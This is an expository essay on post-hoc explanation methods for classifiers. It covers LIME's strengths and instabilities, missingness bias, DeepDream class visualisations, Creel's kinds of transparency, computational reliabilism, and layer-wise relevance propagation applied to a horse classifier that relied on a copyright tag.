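The best linear model starts at 0.46, adds 0.27 for each visible patch of snow and adds nothing for the animal. With these weights, 0.27 is the difference between the average score of the copies that include the left snow, 0.9, and the average score of those that don't, 0.63.

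So LIME correctly picks out the snow. A method that removed one patch at a time would have found nothing, because either patch of snow is enough for a high score. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar problem with simple models trained on product reviews. They limited each model to ten features per review so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those features. A method that removed features one by one did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single feature often has no effect.

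But the size of the weights is misleading. The linear model predicts a score of 0.46 for a photograph with no snow, when the actual score is 0.1. A linear model adds up the separate effect of each feature, so it can't express "either one is enough".

The weights also depend on where the patch boundaries fall. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that responds only when a whole shape is visible. If the shape spans $p$ patches, each gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With four patches, each gets a weight of about 1/8, although hiding any one of them switches the detector off. LIME also can't explain some models by the presence or absence of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

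### Picking explanations to represent the whole model

A LIME explanation describes the classifier's behaviour around one input. To judge the whole classifier, people have to look at several explanations, but they only have the patience for a limited number, $B$. Ribeiro and colleagues' companion method, SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), chooses which $B$ to show them.

SP-LIME starts with a LIME explanation for every available input. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$. The method gives each feature an importance $I_j$, and then looks for a set $V$ of explanations that together mention as much importance as possible:

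$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j$$

Suppose the explanations for three documents contain "Posting" and "Host", only "Posting", and only "God", and every weight is 1. "Posting" has an importance of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), and the other two words have an importance of 1 each. SP-LIME first picks the document with "Posting" and "Host", which covers a total importance of 2.41. It then picks the one with "God", because "Posting" is already covered and the remaining document would add nothing. This greedy selection always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

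SP-LIME requires features that recur across inputs. The same word can appear in many documents, but an image patch belongs to one photograph, and Ribeiro and colleagues left an image version to future work. SP-LIME also doesn't use correct labels, so it doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes. It samples what the classifier usually relies on by favouring features that appear in many explanations, so it could easily miss a fault that affects only a few inputs.

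### Wolves, huskies and snow

LIME's best-known demonstration uses a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained to be bad. They picked 20 training photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

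The subjects were 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the subjects trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Ten of the 27 trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

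That is a big change, and the explanations probably caused most of it. But no comparison group looked again without explanations, so we can't tell how many subjects would have worked it out anyway. Nearly half had already worked it out from ten photographs that included both revealing mistakes.

LIME's explanations highlighted patches of snow in individual photographs. They did not show that relying on snow was a fault, or that the classifier would fail on huskies in snow. The researchers already knew both because they had deliberately trained the classifier to rely on snow, and they made sure that subjects saw a misclassified husky in snow and a misclassified wolf without snow. The subjects knew to be suspicious of the highlighted snow because they understood spurious correlations and knew what a wolf looks like.

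### Two experiments with text

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with text are less famous but give more evidence about LIME's usefulness. A classifier trained on messages from online newsgroups about Christianity and atheism correctly classified 94.0% of the messages held back from training, but partly because of features such as the message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such features by hand. To see which classifier would do better outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

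| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. In the first experiment, people recruited online with no expertise in machine learning compared the two classifiers' explanations for up to six documents, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were 100 people for each combination of explanation method and way of picking documents. All the combinations worked well, but LIME did better than the method that removes words one by one, and SP-LIME's choice of documents did better than a random choice.

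In the second experiment, participants tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for removal. Ten people each looked at explanations for ten documents. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed explanations of each new classifier to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants didn't know those pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With SP-LIME, people removed about 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of them.

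In both experiments LIME located words in documents chosen by an algorithm or at random, so, unlike in the wolf experiment, nobody who knew the fault chose the examples. But the researchers picked a dataset whose fault they already knew, and a layperson could recognise it because "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The second experiment is more convincing because it ended in a repair and tested the repair on new data. It would have been stronger if another group had removed words from a plain list of those most strongly associated with each class, since such a list might have exposed "Posting" just as well.

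### Could the subjects have predicted new mistakes?

Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow, and who can recognise the animals, should be able to predict that it will mislabel huskies on snow and wolves off it. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test whether their subjects could do this. Some of the subjects' predictions would probably have been wrong, because the classifier also responded to light backgrounds. A highlighted patch of snow doesn't show whether brightness or texture matters, so a subject might not have expected the classifier to mislabel a husky on pale sand.

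Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the missing test with a similar classifier and 242 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, and most groups also saw heat maps. They then predicted its output for seven new photographs without heat maps. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so naming the animal would not have helped. Participants who never saw heat maps were right 56%, 66% and 63% of the time in the three rounds, while those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 78%, 86% and 84% of the time. The study didn't include LIME but did include Occlusion, a related method that covers parts of an image and records the change in output. Participants who saw Occlusion maps were right 71%, 76% and 78% of the time.

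The same approach failed on a more realistic problem. Colin and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and chose two classes that it often confused, kit foxes and red foxes. None of the six heat-map methods helped participants predict the network's output. The researchers suggest that the maps show where to look but not what matters there. Knowing where to look is enough when the classifier relies on snow, but it helps little when the maps highlight similar-looking parts of both foxes. The study used only three datasets, so this explanation is little more than a plausible hypothesis.

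Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked trained undergraduates to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. With LIME, their accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for a model that predicted income from census-style records. For a model that classified film reviews, it rose by 1 point, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't seem to predict how much they helped.

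### Why the same prediction can get different explanations

LIME picks its copies at random, so running it twice can give two different explanations of the same prediction. According to *Green LIME*, this is the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no less arbitrary. Making more copies is a better remedy. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the explanation approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, but the number needed may be large. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that on a collection of film reviews, explanations from fewer than about 4,000 copies could change substantially when that number changed slightly.

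Randomness may not be LIME's worst problem on images. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared its rankings of the top ten patches. The average agreement was 0.89, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Making more copies doesn't remove every source of instability in LIME's explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added a little noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's output barely changed, but LIME's explanation sometimes changed dramatically. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) tried several ways of dividing an image into patches and got very different explanations. LIME's default method of division agreed least with the areas that a person had marked as relevant, although a classifier might not use those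 areas.

Users also have to choose $\sigma$, which sets how local the explanation is. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this choice as difficult when inputs have many features, and reports that LIME struggles to find the variables that matter locally when a model follows different rules in different regions. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, points out that users who see an explanation change can't tell whether the instability comes from LIME or from the classifier.

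### The trouble with blanking things out

LIME relies on the classifier's output for a copy with parts removed reflecting only the parts that remain. Most image networks can't process an image with a hole in it, so LIME has to fill the gap. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that the filling can influence the output more than the rest of the image does. When they blacked out random squares, the standard network ResNet-50 predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". With a quarter of the image gone, most of its predictions had little to do with the original subject. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

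To see how the bias affects LIME, they explained the same predictions using eight different colours to fill the removed patches. For ResNet-50, the top patches from two different colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would. They then blacked out the patches LIME had ranked highest to see whether the prediction changed. It did, but about as quickly as when they blacked out random patches. This is the usual test of an explanation's faithfulness, but it couldn't distinguish LIME's ranking from a random one because it suffers from the same bias.

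Jain and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches and can run with some of them left out altogether. When they did this, LIME's explanations clearly beat random ones. The second is to retrain the network on images with missing squares. This also worked, but the explanations then apply to the retrained network, which may not have the same faults as the original.

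Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A network correctly found a brain tumour in a scan, but its output flipped to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class $c$ on masked images, $p'_c$, and on complete ones, $p_c$:

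$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \ln \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

If a network predicts "healthy" for 50% of the complete scans and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. A bias of zero means only that the overall proportions match, so individual predictions could still be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Sridhar and colleagues adjust the network's output scores with a small linear formula, without changing the network itself. They fit the formula so that the adjusted prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and on brain scans it improved the explanations from both LIME and SHAP by the researchers' measure. But the target stays "tumour" even when the mask hides the tumour, so the formula may also remove some of the change in prediction that LIME is supposed to detect.

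Another approach is to fill the hidden patches with realistic content. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fill colours on a photograph of a plaster that a network had labelled "band-aid", and LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of them. The plaster came first when they used an inpainting model, which fills gaps with plausible content, and masked an area slightly larger than the patch. Without the larger mask, the model could sometimes reconstruct the missing object from traces at its edges. Over 100 photographs, explanations made with inpainting scored better than ordinary LIME on a standard quality measure but were slightly less consistent from run to run, at 0.85 against 0.89.

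Both the software's default and inpainting might have failed on the wolf photos. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important patch can get a weight near zero if its replacement looks like the original. The default fills each patch with its own average colour, so a patch of even snow would stay white, and an inpainting model would probably fill a gap in a snowfield with more snow. Ribeiro and colleagues' grey patches at least hid the snow. Replacing all the snow with grass would better test whether the classifier relies on it, but only someone who already suspected the snow would think to do that.

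## Image visualisations of dumbbells and three kinds of transparency

LIME starts with a particular input, so it could show the snow in particular photographs of wolves. Another method starts with a class, such as "banana", and generates a picture that the image classifier scores highly for that class. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, includes several such pictures. The ones for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), uses these pictures and LIME to argue that transparency involves more than tracing successes and failures to a model's parts.

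### How to make a picture of a class

The procedure begins with an image of random noise. At each step, a program calculates how small changes to the pixels would affect the network's score for the class, and then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it. This doesn't work very well by itself, so Mordvintsev and colleagues also required the image to share some statistical properties with natural images, such as neighbouring pixels having related values. A common way to write the goal is

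$$I^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{I}\;\bigl[S_c(I) - \lambda R(I)\bigr]$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $I$, $R(I)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The program approaches the goal by repeating the step

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial I}\bigl[S_c(I) - \lambda R(I)\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ is a small number. A gradient heat map displays the gradient of the score for an existing image, whereas this procedure uses the gradient to build a new one.

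The blog post also describes a technique that starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer of the network responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird looks more like one after each pass. Google later released the code as DeepDream (Olah and Satyanarayan 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*). Creel uses that name for the dumbbell pictures too.

Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to learn what is essential to a dumbbell, and suggested that it might never have been shown one without an arm. They don't report checking the training images, or testing the network on photographs of dumbbells that nobody was holding. Such a test would have been useful, because networks that make very different mistakes can produce the same picture.

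Suppose three networks score an image by adding points for a dumbbell and points for an arm, and label it "dumbbell" if the total is at least 2.5. Network A gives 3 points for a dumbbell and 1 for an arm, network B gives 2 for each, and network C gives 1 for a dumbbell and 3 for an arm.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell and arm | 4: dumbbell | 4: dumbbell | 4: dumbbell |
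| Dumbbell alone | 3: dumbbell | 2: other | 1: other |
| Arm alone | 1: other | 2: other | 3: dumbbell |

All three networks give their highest score to a dumbbell with an arm, so the procedure would draw that for each of them. But network A classifies every image correctly, network B misses the dumbbell that nobody is holding, and network C also mistakes a bare arm for a dumbbell. The picture shows which features raise the score, but finding out which mistakes result requires running the networks on images that contain only one of the features.

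It's also debatable whether the arms are a fault. Creel defines an artifact as a result or behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want. She points out that arms help the network recognise dumbbells, and that people make dumbbells to lift them. The researchers treated the arms as a mistake because of their own idea of what a dumbbell is. This seems right, though the network's purpose matters too. Relying on arms might do little harm in a program that sorts gym photographs, but it could ruin one that counts stock in a sports shop.

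### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel is concerned with systems that are opaque even to skilled people who have full access to them, not with trade secrets. She disagrees with Humphreys, who suggested that where scientists can't eliminate opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. She thinks scientists, modellers and the public have good reason to want transparency because it helps them explain results and detect artifacts. Often no one can check a computer's result by other means. She proposes distinguishing three kinds of transparency, so that people can pursue the kind they need even when they can't have all three.

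Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Creel's examples of programs that can lack it include those produced by genetic programming, which assembles many small fragments into programs and makes the programs compete at a task. It then swaps parts between the best performers, mutates them at random and repeats the competition. The winning program may be so long and unintuitive that people know the general type of algorithm it uses but not the algorithm itself.

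Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, and may understand the algorithm without understanding a particular implementation. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. By comparing the results, they uncovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. They could see that something was wrong before anyone understood what it was, so people can sometimes detect a fault without structural transparency, although the fault is then harder to find in the code.

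Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Balloon-borne telescopes, for example, fly where cosmic rays can flip bits in their hardware and corrupt their measurements. The algorithm and the code may both be correct, so studying them would not reveal the problem. Creel also includes faults in the data under run transparency. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same crimes, a program that predicts reoffending from arrest records will produce biased predictions, and nobody could discover this by reading its code.

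Creel argues that people can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Neural networks are a good counterexample to Humphreys's hope that breaking a computation down into acceptable steps would also reveal the overall algorithm. Someone who has the weights can follow an image through every unit of a small network and predict its output without knowing why the network classifies images correctly or how much each unit contributes. A network also involves two algorithms. People wrote the training procedure and know how it works, but they usually want a post-hoc explanation to reveal the rule that training produces.

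### An election model as a test case

Lenhard and Winsberg's analytic understanding requires knowing how much each sub-model contributes to a model's successes and failures. Creel regards it as a version of structural transparency. She argues that it does not guarantee full transparency and isn't useful for every purpose.

Creel's main example is a 1978 model by Ray Fair, which suggests that the economy influences elections more than anything else does, so that a strong economy gets the party in power re-elected. The correlation is fairly robust, but later researchers did not accept the model as a satisfying theory because it leaves out how the economy affects the result. Creel argues that the model lets people trace a prediction's success or failure to the economic component, but gives them no high-level understanding of the effect.

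The trouble is that the missing understanding concerns elections. Suppose a simple model predicts the governing party's vote share $V$ from economic growth $g$, both in per cent:

$$V = 46 + 2g$$

If growth is 3%, the model predicts 52%, and 6 of those percentage points come from the economy. Nothing about the model's workings remains hidden. We don't know why people vote this way, but Lenhard and Winsberg's criterion concerns understanding the model. The example therefore doesn't show that somebody could localise the successes and failures of a model that remains opaque.

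Creel could reply that scientists build models to understand something else, and that a bare correlation doesn't help them do so. That is true, but a bare correlation would be no more helpful if the model had all three of her kinds of transparency.

Her conclusion is still plausible, and a case from Lenhard's work supports it better. If the chemical engineers he observed had traced an error to the commercial module whose code they couldn't read, they would have located the failure without learning what algorithm the module used.

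The election model also raises a difficulty for localisation that Creel doesn't discuss. Suppose a scandal lowers the governing party's vote share by 5 points. The prediction is now wrong because the model leaves out scandals, though its economic term may be perfectly accurate. A list of how much each part of the model contributes could easily miss this. The scientists who compared simulations of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere did trace one model's unusual results to missing chemical reactions, but they knew what the other models contained.

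### What LIME and the dumbbell pictures reveal

Creel imagines doctors using LIME on a classifier that diagnoses illness from patients' records. LIME might list sneezing and a headache as the main evidence for a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctors can compare this short list with their own knowledge of flu, whereas a trace of the classifier's calculations would be useless to them. Creel concludes that LIME provides a type of functional transparency, restricted to a single decision. It doesn't show how the classifier's components produce the decision, so it provides no structural transparency, and it doesn't localise success or failure in Lenhard and Winsberg's sense.

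The qualification "a type of" matters because LIME's linear model is not the classifier's algorithm. In the earlier example with three patches, the linear model picked out both patches of snow but couldn't represent the classifier's rule that either one was enough.

Creel makes two claims about LIME's usefulness for finding faults that conflict if taken literally. She writes that its linear model "would not be of much use in detecting problems" with how the original system functions. She then says that LIME can help detect artifacts, which she defines in computers as problems in functioning. For instance, LIME can show that a classifier treats toe injuries as an important sign of myopia.

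She probably has two tasks in mind, noticing that a classifier has learned a strange correlation and finding which part of the computation is responsible. LIME may help people with the first, but it can't help them with the second. This fits her comment that a step-by-step trace would reveal some artifacts and LIME would reveal others. Even so, she understates what LIME can do for people who maintain a classifier. People improved Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier by marking irrelevant words in LIME's explanations, and they didn't need to know which part of the classifier had processed those words.

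She may also overstate how far people can trust LIME to detect artifacts. She says it gives faithful access to features that the decision depends on, but Jain and colleagues found that, for a standard image network, the patches LIME chose varied enormously with the colour used to fill in removed parts of the image. An engineer who sees toe injuries on LIME's list should first change that entry in some patients' records and check whether the classifier's output changes.

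The dumbbell pictures also reveal an artifact without showing which component causes it. Creel explains that many units in the network respond to slightly different aspects of dumbbells and arms. Engineers can see which units are active, but the units' contributions overlap so much that it is hard to decide which to modify. This is the fuzzy modularity that Lenhard and Winsberg described in climate models. Engineers therefore tend to retrain the network, perhaps after adding pictures of dumbbells without arms. Olah and Satyanarayan report that researchers later used the same visualisation techniques to show what individual units do, which at least gives engineers something to examine inside the network.

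Creel says that visualisation allowed the Google researchers to eliminate the artifact, but Mordvintsev and colleagues say only that it can help correct such problems, and they don't describe retraining the network. Creel also classifies visualisation as a source of run transparency, because the pictures revealed that many of the training images of dumbbells contained arms. This is questionable, because the program made the pictures from the trained network without consulting the training images. The pictures are direct evidence of what the network responds to, which sounds more like functional transparency. Any conclusion about the training images is a further inference, which someone could check by looking at those images.

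Retraining is also a less precise remedy than replacing a component. When climate scientists restored an old cloud scheme in CESM2, they could leave the rest of the model alone, whereas retraining with armless dumbbells may change every weight in the network. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even researchers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learns. Small differences in the initial weights can lead to very different results, each adjustment affects later ones, and the process is sensitive to the training data. Retraining might remove the reliance on arms but introduce another shortcut, so engineers would have to test the new network on much more than dumbbells.

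### Trust without transparency

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can be justified in believing a program's results without understanding how it produces them, as long as the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. A customer needs to know whether the machine is reliable to judge what the next cup will be like, but doesn't need to know how its pump works.

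People then need some way to tell whether a program is reliable. Durán and Formanek suggest four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real system.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether substantially different models give the same result. One team compared a simulation of an epidemic that represented individual Italians with another built on population and travel data.
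- The history of which methods have worked and which have failed.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

Traditional reliabilism doesn't require a believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers to give reasons for trusting each source of evidence, and admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) applies the view to machine learning. Durán groups the indicators of reliability into technical performance, the use of scientific knowledge and expertise in building the system, and scrutiny by the communities that decide whether to accept its results. He doesn't think good performance is enough, and gives the example of a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by face. Its AUC was 0.954.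 When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable, because criminality is a social and legal category and the network has no connection to what researchers know about it.

Durán adds that transparency would not help here, because the functions that produced a label can't also justify believing it. But people can also use an explanation to challenge a classifier. If a faithful heat map showed that the network responded to the borders of the photographs, we would have good reason to reject its labels. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of post-hoc explanation could compare the features a network uses with expert knowledge.

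The main objection to reliabilism is that a good record does not show where a model will fail. Durán partly anticipates this by defining reliability as a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a record of having done so. But that range is hard to determine. He describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, as having been successful in the United States, though reporters found that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgement.

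*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can define a future-proof range of application for a model, because it may fail in circumstances that we can't yet imagine. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, add that it is unclear how to judge when tests have been sufficient and diverse enough. For instance, the hypothetical classifier that relied on a scanner's mark had a good record, with no sign that it would fail at a second hospital.

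*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the suggestion that when a doctor and a system disagree, people should believe whichever is more reliable. Which one is more reliable can depend on which patients it is measured on. A system might do better than the doctor across all patients with a disease, but worse on the small group to which the present patient belongs.

A reliabilist can answer that indicators of reliability include much more than past accuracy. Durán lists tests on unfamiliar kinds of data and good practice in collecting data, and either might have exposed the mark. He also accepts that this evidence is provisional, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly treats it as defeasible, meaning that later findings can overturn it. But people are unlikely to test the classifier on unmarked images unless they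 suspect that the mark matters, and a post-hoc explanation could give them that suspicion. Reliabilists therefore have no reason to reject explanations. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, uses computational reliabilism to support them, arguing that researchers can validate an explanation method without fully understanding the mechanism it explains.

Sometimes independent checks make explanations unnecessary. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes. Its measurements are too sparse to determine a single image, so astronomers use several algorithms that fill the gaps under different assumptions. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the algorithms mostly produce a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on it depend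 on the algorithm. From this comparison, the astronomers trust the ring and treat the spots as artifacts. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could likewise trust opaque machine-learning methods if other methods provide independent checks.

Independence is hard to achieve with classifiers. Ten networks trained on X-rays from the first hospital might all learn to rely on the mark, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. Testing them on the second hospital's images would be a much better check.

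Doboszewski and Elder also describe a case where reliable images are not enough. To learn about the physics of Sagittarius A*, astronomers simulate the hot plasma around it, and they have tested these simulations against eleven constraints from observations. No simulation satisfied all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one constraint when the astronomers ran it for longer. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because scientists can't confidently say which features account for their successes and failures. This is close to Lenhard and Winsberg's criterion, which is clearly useful here because astronomers need to know what to change to improve a failing simulation.

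### Explanations as idealised models

Critics of post-hoc explanation often complain that it creates an illusion of understanding. LIME's linear model doesn't compute what the classifier computes and doesn't always give the same outputs. Creel herself says that LIME wraps an "ersatz explanation" around the program's true functioning.

Defenders can accept these facts but deny that they are fatal. They see an explanation as an idealised model of the classifier, or a "model of a model", a term that *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) takes from the philosopher Will Fleisher. Scientists use many idealised models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature as if its molecules exerted no forces on one another. Real molecules do, but the law is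 accurate enough under many conditions, and learning it helps students understand gases better.

The false assumption also has advantages. It keeps the calculation simple and shows the user that forces between molecules make little difference under those conditions. LIME's simplifications can have similar advantages. Its linear model is easy to read, leaves out parts of the input that have little effect, and concentrates on inputs similar to the original. That may suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, even though the lender's network also responds to many other things.

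This seems to be a good answer to the claim that a simplified explanation can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation from LIME is a good idealisation. Physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate because they can compare it with measurements and more accurate equations, whereas LIME's users often don't know where its linear model is inaccurate. They can partly find out by using the explanation to predict the classifier's outputs on new inputs. Heat maps passed this test in only some of Colin and colleagues' experiments.

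Schuster and Boge warn that agreement among several methods isn't enough reason to trust an explanation, since all the methods may be wrong. For example, the methods that Clark and colleagues tested all highlighted a watermark that some of the networks did not rely on. Schuster and Boge want evidence first that each method gives consistent explanations in related cases.

### From the model to the world

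Some scientists hope to learn about the world by explaining a model. They might train a network to predict a disease, find out which features it relies on and treat those features as clues to how the disease works. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not justify such conclusions.

Let $f$ be the real process, $h$ the model trained to predict its outcomes and $g$ the explanation of the model:

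$$f \;\longleftarrow\; h \;\longleftarrow\; g$$

Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the outputs of $h$ with the outcomes of $f$, and faithfulness by comparing $g$ with $h$. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its outputs the same way as the real process.

For example, a shop assistant might stack cans in rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $n$, and count them by adding up the rows. One program predicts the assistant's total by adding the same numbers, while another calculates $n(n+1)/2$. Both give 10 for four rows, and they agree for any number of rows. Each program can be explained faithfully, but only the first program's explanation also describes how the assistant counts. Someone who knew only that a program was reliable and its explanation faithful could not tell whether the explanation also described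 the assistant's method.

Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions, and deny only that it justifies claims about mechanisms. If researchers built their causal assumptions into the model, a faithful explanation might describe the real mechanism, but only because the researchers had put it there. Explanations can suggest hypotheses, though Oh and Jin think even a hypothesis needs some support from existing theory or other evidence before it deserves attention. This is less optimistic than Oh's 2024 paper, which defended explanations as tools for producing scientific knowledge. But that paper also required empirical validation, so the two are compatible if the validation includes evidence about the phenomenon itself.

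The argument is convincing, and it identifies what went wrong with Creel's election example, in which people understood the model but not the elections. It is less of a problem for someone looking for a classifier's faults, because "this network relies on arms" is a claim about the network. They still need to know about the world to decide whether that reliance is a fault.

One of Oh and Jin's cases even gives a reason to want explanations. Suppose that, in every population researchers can test, patients with a certain disease lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy patients. One classifier responds to the disease and another to the posture. They make the same predictions on all the available data, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one could, but researchers would have to produce it deliberately, for instance by altering an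 existing image. Oh and Jin use the example to show that a record of correct predictions reveals little about why a model works. A faithful explanation could reveal more, because it would point to posture for one classifier and to signs of disease for the other. It would also give researchers a reason to create the image that could confirm the difference.

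## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: finding a shortcut by sorting heat maps

An explanation can suggest a test that nobody had thought to run. This happened in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), with a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. This public collection of 9,963 photographs had been a standard benchmark for years. The classifier recognised some of the horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

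Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. In machine learning, the term means much the same as relying on a shortcut.

The horse classifier, which was not a neural network, described small areas of the photograph with statistics known as a Fisher vector, and a linear rule turned these into a score for each class. It calculated separate statistics for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quarters, so it could easily learn that something in a particular corner mattered. For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted a neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two models were almost equally good at ranking photographs with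 horses above those without, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. But the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner.

The researchers then looked more closely and found copyright tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tags were equally common in the training and test sets, so test accuracy could not have revealed the problem.

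### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature-attribution method. LRP passes the model's score for a class backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit divides the share of the score it receives among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions.

Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, usually the output of $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. Let $R_j$ be the relevance that unit $j$ has received. The basic rule is

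$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Nothing is lost along the way, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a tag and an animal, and two units between the inputs and the score for "horse".

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from the tag | 3 | 0 |
| Contribution from the animal | 1 | 2 |
| Unit's contribution to the score | 8 | 2 |

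The score is 10. Three quarters of unit 1's input came from the tag, so the tag gets three quarters of its 8 points. All of unit 2's points go to the animal:

$$R_{\text{tag}} = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 8 + \tfrac{0}{2}\cdot 2 = 6, \qquad R_{\text{animal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 8 + \tfrac{2}{2}\cdot 2 = 4$$

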